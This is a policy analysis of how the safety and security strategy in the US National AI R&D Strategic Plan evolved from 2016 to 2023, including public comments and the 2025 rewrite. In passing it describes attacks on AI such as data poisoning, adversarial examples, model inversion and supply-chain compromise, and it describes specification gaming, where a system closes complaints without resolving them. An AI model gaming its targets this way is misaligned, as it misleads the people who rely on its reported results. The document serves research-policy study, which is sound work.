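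STPI's studies were not designed to measure spending on AI safety research. The workforce report lists specialists in AI oversight and safety among the staff that agencies probably need, and the NAIRR task force expected shared computing to help safety researchers. To measure the spending, agencies would have to agree on what counts as AI safety research and label their grants and contracts accordingly. Safety was a priority in all three editions of the plan, but without those labels officials could not use these reports to check whether agencies funded it accordingly.

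## How the strategy on safe and secure AI changed

Strategy 4, on the safety and security of AI systems, has kept its title, but its text has changed a great deal. The 2019 update kept almost everything from 2016 and added a long passage on attacks and testing. The 2023 update rewrote the text and cut it from almost four pages to two. It is the first edition to mention existential risk under this strategy, but it leaves out most of the long-term safety research that the earlier editions proposed.

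### Five research aims in 2016

The NITRD task force began from the principle that people need assurance that an AI system will operate safely, securely and under control before it comes into wide use. It gave four reasons why this is difficult:

- AI systems work in surroundings with too many possible conditions to test them all.
- Systems that go on learning after release can behave unpredictably.
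- The goals that programmers give a system may differ from the goals they had in mind, a problem called goal misspecification.
- People respond to a system in different ways, and their responses affect its safety.

The text then has five subheadings, each with its own research aim. The first is "Improving explainability and transparency". An explainable system can give users the reasons for its results, which a doctor needs to justify a diagnosis. Deep learning systems mostly could not do this. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, are explainable but generally less accurate.

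"Building trust" is about reliable systems, clear interfaces and trained operators. Under "Enhancing verification and validation", the task force distinguished verification, which establishes that a system meets its formal specification, from validation, which establishes that it meets the user's needs. Suppose the specification for a self-driving car requires it to stop within 40 metres on a dry road. Tests showing that it always does so would verify the car, but they would not validate it for someone who drives mostly on ice.

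"Securing against attacks" introduces adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can compromise AI. They might contaminate the data a system learns from, change its algorithms, or disguise an object so the system fails to recognise it.

The last subheading is "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Value alignment means making a system's goals match what people want. The task force was concerned about AI that might eventually rewrite its own software, which it called "recursive self-improvement", and asked for four kinds of research:

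- systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system can infer its users' values, goals or intentions
- frameworks of values that provably withstand a system's changes to itself

### What the 2019 update added

The National Science and Technology Council kept the four reasons and five subheadings in 2019 with only small wording changes. It added a new passage above them, "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems", which describes three ways to attack AI. An attacker can make a system do the wrong thing with an adversarial example, an input altered to cause an error. Data poisoning makes a system learn the wrong thing, and model inversion makes it reveal the wrong thing, such as private information from its training data. The Council acknowledged that technical solutions to these problems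 "remain elusive".

They also extended safety work to a system's whole life, from design and data collection to operation and monitoring. They wanted algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attackers, and new metrics and benchmarks for the safety of "increasingly powerful systems".

A box lists recent agency programs. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office, announced two programs on AI security in December 2018, and DARPA announced a third in February 2019, all dealing with attacks. The other entries are federal guidance on automated vehicles and a Defense Department commitment to lead in military ethics and AI safety. No program in the box is about self-modifying systems or value alignment, although the plan had called for such research three years earlier. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that agencies took up the security half of the strategy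 first.

### The 2023 rewrite

In 2023 the National Science and Technology Council replaced the five subheadings with two, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI". It also defined safety and security for the first time. Safety means "mitigating against a system producing new harm", and security means monitoring a system's integrity.

The new text focuses mainly on how much testing is enough before release when a system's outputs vary or people cannot fully explain them. It proposes testing methods that keep up with larger models, and formal methods, which use mathematics to set limits on a system's behaviour. It also calls for ways to test AI as one component of a larger system, since parts that are safe separately may interact badly. Finally, it proposes giving more researchers access to large models, so that safety work does not depend on the few organisations able to build them.

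The security half of the strategy adds material on red teaming, in which trusted people act as attackers, and on the supply chain. Developers rely on a small number of software tools, so an attacker who compromised one could reach many AI systems.

| Subject | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subheadings | Five | The same five, under a new opening passage | Two |
| When safety work happens | Before "widespread use" | "in all stages of the AI system lifecycle" | In all stages, with a focus on testing before release |
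| Explainability | Own subheading | Own subheading | Mainly in Strategy 3 |
| Trust | Own subheading | Own subheading, and a theme of the new passage | Mainly in Strategy 2 |
| Verification and validation | Own subheading | Own subheading, with more on proving that systems meet specifications | Part of "Building Safe AI" |
| Attacks | Contaminated data, changed algorithms, disguised objects | Adds model inversion and provable defences | Adds red teaming and the supply chain |
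| Long-term safety | "recursive self-improvement" | The same text, plus "containment" | "existential risk" |

The strategy's position on "safety by design" changed less than it appears to have. The 2019 plan warned that the phrase might suggest that only designers need to think about safety. The next plan adopted "Safety by Design" as a slogan, but used it to mean attention to safety at every stage, as the 2019 plan had wanted.

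### Long-term risks from highly capable AI

The 2016 edition has the most detailed research agenda on long-term risk, although the NITRD task force wrote under Strategy 1 that most researchers thought general AI was still decades away. General AI here means a system with the flexibility of human intelligence across many kinds of task. The task force did not mention catastrophe in the text of Strategy 4, but a footnote cites a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI. The 2019 edition has the same paragraph and citation.

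The 2023 edition describes the danger more bluntly. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that long-term risks include "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". It also warned that AI could become so entangled in daily life that it causes large social or environmental problems nobody can now predict. The third risk it named is specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet a numerical target without doing the task behind it. For example, a customer service program scored on how many complaints it closes might close them without answering them. It is odd to call this a long-term risk, since researchers had already documented it in existing systems.

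However, the 2023 plan says little about how to address these risks, only that they are hard to quantify and need more research. It doesn't propose any of the four research topics from 2016 for dealing with them. The closest it comes is a call, under security, for metrics of "goal alignment". An agency could have turned the 2016 list into a request for research proposals, but the 2023 paragraph offers few specifics to base one on.

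The new text also fits awkwardly with Strategy 1, which sets priorities "toward the vision of general-purpose AI systems". It calls for safeguards and for research on false or biased outputs, but does not discuss whether progress towards general AI should wait for progress on the existential risk named in Strategy 4.

### Safety in the 2018 comments

Safety is not among the seven areas that STPI reported from the 2018 comments, or among the nine main themes of the NSCAI memo. However, according to NSCAI's notes, at least a dozen of the 42 responses they cover raised the safety or security of AI systems. STPI analysed the responses by strategy, so it probably had a category for these comments, although its published summary does not mention them.

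The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2018) submitted the most detailed comments on record. It asked the government to create and fund a discipline of AI safety engineering. The table compares this and other requests with the next edition of the plan.

| Respondent | Request | In Strategy 4 in 2019? |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | A funded discipline of AI safety engineering | Partly: research should borrow from safety engineering, but there is no new discipline |
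| AAAI | Possible limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions | No |
| OpenAI | Priority for investment in AI safety research | Partly: the text calls for investment but does not rank it above other research |
| EPIC, a privacy group | A duty to shut down systems that people can no longer control | No |
| ISACA, an association of IT auditors | A control framework for testing resistance to attacks | Largely: the text calls for "control frameworks" and benchmarks for safety |
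| IEEE-USA, an engineers' society | Research on resilience and on verifying deep neural networks | Yes, in general terms |
| IDA's defense centre | A system of evidence that AI is dependable | Partly: the text covers proof and testing, but not a system of evidence |

The research requests did better than the requests for rules. That is to be expected of a plan limited to research.

One request may have influenced the wording. AAAI advised the new discipline to study "existing practices in safety engineering in other engineering fields" and compared AI with other "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". The 2019 passage has nearly the same words in a single sentence. The writers may have taken them from the response, or both may have used an earlier text. AAAI thought that losing control of AI was no different from losing control of other autonomous systems, but the 2019 writers added that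 AI also has problems of its own, which need new techniques.

AAAI also reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI", and warned against letting false perceptions of threat limit research. The committees nevertheless kept the 2016 paragraph on self-improving systems.

The National Science and Technology Council reported in its own summary of the comments that the public wanted more attention to trustworthy AI, which it described in terms of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The new passage in Strategy 4 has "trustworthy" in its title but deals mostly with attacks and verification, so it covers only part of what the public wanted.

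### Safety in the 2022 comments

By 2022 the subject was more prominent. The National Science and Technology Council reported that most of the responses referred to Strategy 3, on ethics, or Strategy 4, on safety and security. But this figure combines the two, so it does not show how many respondents wrote about safety.

MITRE (2022) proposed that the plan itself merge the two strategies into one called "Ensure Trustworthy AI", or at least link them more strongly in the text. It reasoned that "trustworthy" had once referred mainly to safety and security, and that AI specialists now also used it for ethical and social concerns. The 2019 edition discusses these topics in many places, and MITRE thought a single discussion with clear definitions would make them easier to understand and harder to overlook.

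There is a good case for merging the strategies, because a test that shows errors concentrated in one group of people is evidence about both fairness and reliability. But a merged strategy would have made it harder to tell whether agencies were funding technical safety research or work on ethics and privacy.

The committees did not merge the strategies and added only brief cross-references between them. Strategy 1 mentions assurance and trust "as reflected in Strategy 3 and Strategy 4", and Strategy 4 refers once to Strategy 3. The committees also moved explainability and trust out of Strategy 4, although MITRE had wanted to bring the topics together.

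The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2022), a think tank, asked in its *RFI Response* for safety research that keeps pace as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. It argued that wider use could make harm more frequent, and that use in high-stakes settings could make harm more severe. It saw a growing potential for catastrophe in crucial sectors such as agriculture, and in general-purpose systems used across many sectors. The institute also argued that safer AI would bring economic benefits because people could use it in more sensitive settings.

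Much of this resembles the 2023 text, including the points about testing methods that scale, the risk of entangling AI in daily life, and doubts about safety slowing adoption. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since the 2019 edition already called for methods that scale with AI's capability. The institute wrote of "catastrophic harm", so the 2023 text's stronger reference to existential risk came from elsewhere.

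The institute also wanted international partnerships to discourage countries from racing to build unsafe AI, and suggested including China where appropriate. The new Strategy 9 covers international collaboration, including a "global culture" of trustworthy AI. The institute asked whose values AI should follow, because a system that serves one person needs a different design from one that serves society. Strategy 4 does not address that question, and the 2023 edition no longer has a subheading on value alignment.

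The first of 15 recommendations in *Recommendations to OSTP*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was to be cautious about long-term research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI. The 2023 edition omits the earlier subheading "Fostering research on human-like AI", which is consistent with this advice. But general-purpose AI remains a goal of Strategy 1, so the committees accepted at most part of the advice.

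### Other explanations for the changes

Progress in AI clearly shaped the 2023 edition. The National Science and Technology Council mentions GPT-4 under Strategy 1. OpenAI released that model in March 2023, a year after the comments came in, so the writers must have updated the text on their own initiative. The growth of large models would also explain the new emphasis in Strategy 4 on testing at scale and on access for outside researchers. In 2019 the writers gave the discovery of new kinds of attack as the reason for much of their new passage.

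Executive orders explain less of the change. In the National Science and Technology Council's summary, the main directives of the February 2019 order concern research funding, data and computing, technical standards, and training, and none is specifically about safety. President Biden's order on safe and secure AI came in October 2023, too late to influence the edition published that May.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) probably had more influence. In January 2023 it published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Strategy 4 takes its definitions of safety and security from a workshop report, and the National Science and Technology Council notes that this usage is consistent with the framework. Ten of the 27 writers came from NIST, which may also help explain why the new text emphasises testing and standards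 so heavily. This is an inference, because the plan does not record who wrote which passage.

Agencies influenced the strategy from the start. The NITRD task force took its four reasons why AI safety is difficult largely from a 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems.

The 2019 edition added passages above the old text, so its writers did not have to choose what to remove. The next edition condensed the previous two into one, and its writers may have cut the four long-term research topics to save space rather than because they thought them unimportant. The known comments on safety include no request to drop these topics.

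### The rewrite that began in 2025

On 29 April 2025, the NITRD coordination office published a request for information on a new plan on behalf of OSTP. The office asked how officials could rewrite the previous administration's plan to make the United States "the unrivaled world leader in AI", according to NITRD. The new plan would cover federal research over the next three to five years. Its aims would be to speed up innovation, strengthen the economy and national security, promote "human flourishing", and maintain American dominance in AI.

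NITRD's summary of the request does not mention safety. The 2023 edition opens by saying that the country "must first work to manage its risks" in order to benefit from AI. The emphasis clearly changed, but the summary briefly describes aims rather than listing research topics, and security research could fit under national security.

The comment period closed on 29 May, and NITRD posted 333 responses, several times as many as in either earlier round. OSTP also planned to consider the submissions it had received for the AI Action Plan.

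Think tanks disagreed about what the plan should put first. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) recommended in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) that federal research make "unlocking AI" its guiding goal, followed by work on how technical design affects performance. ITIF argued that the plan had always reflected the priorities of the administration in office. This is only partly true of Strategy 4, since the first Trump administration kept nearly all of the Obama administration's text, including the paragraph on self-improving AI.

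The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) put more emphasis on risk in its *Response to OSTP RFI*. It wanted the plan to support responsible innovation while preserving the country's technological lead, and presented these aims as compatible. It also warned of substantial challenges, including foreign adversaries.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected that commercial incentives alone would leave some kinds of research underfunded, even though US firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times as much as Chinese firms. The 2016 plan relied on the same reasoning, which could justify federal money for safety research even in a plan about leadership. It would apply best to work whose benefits no single company can capture, such as shared testing methods, and less well to fixing faults that drive away a company's customers.

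In March 2026 NITRD's page on the request still described the new plan in the future tense. This suggests the plan had not yet come out, though the office may not have updated the page. The next update was due around May 2026 under the National AI Initiative Act's three-year cycle. It is uncertain whether OSTP published it later in the year and, if so, whether the plan kept Strategy 4.
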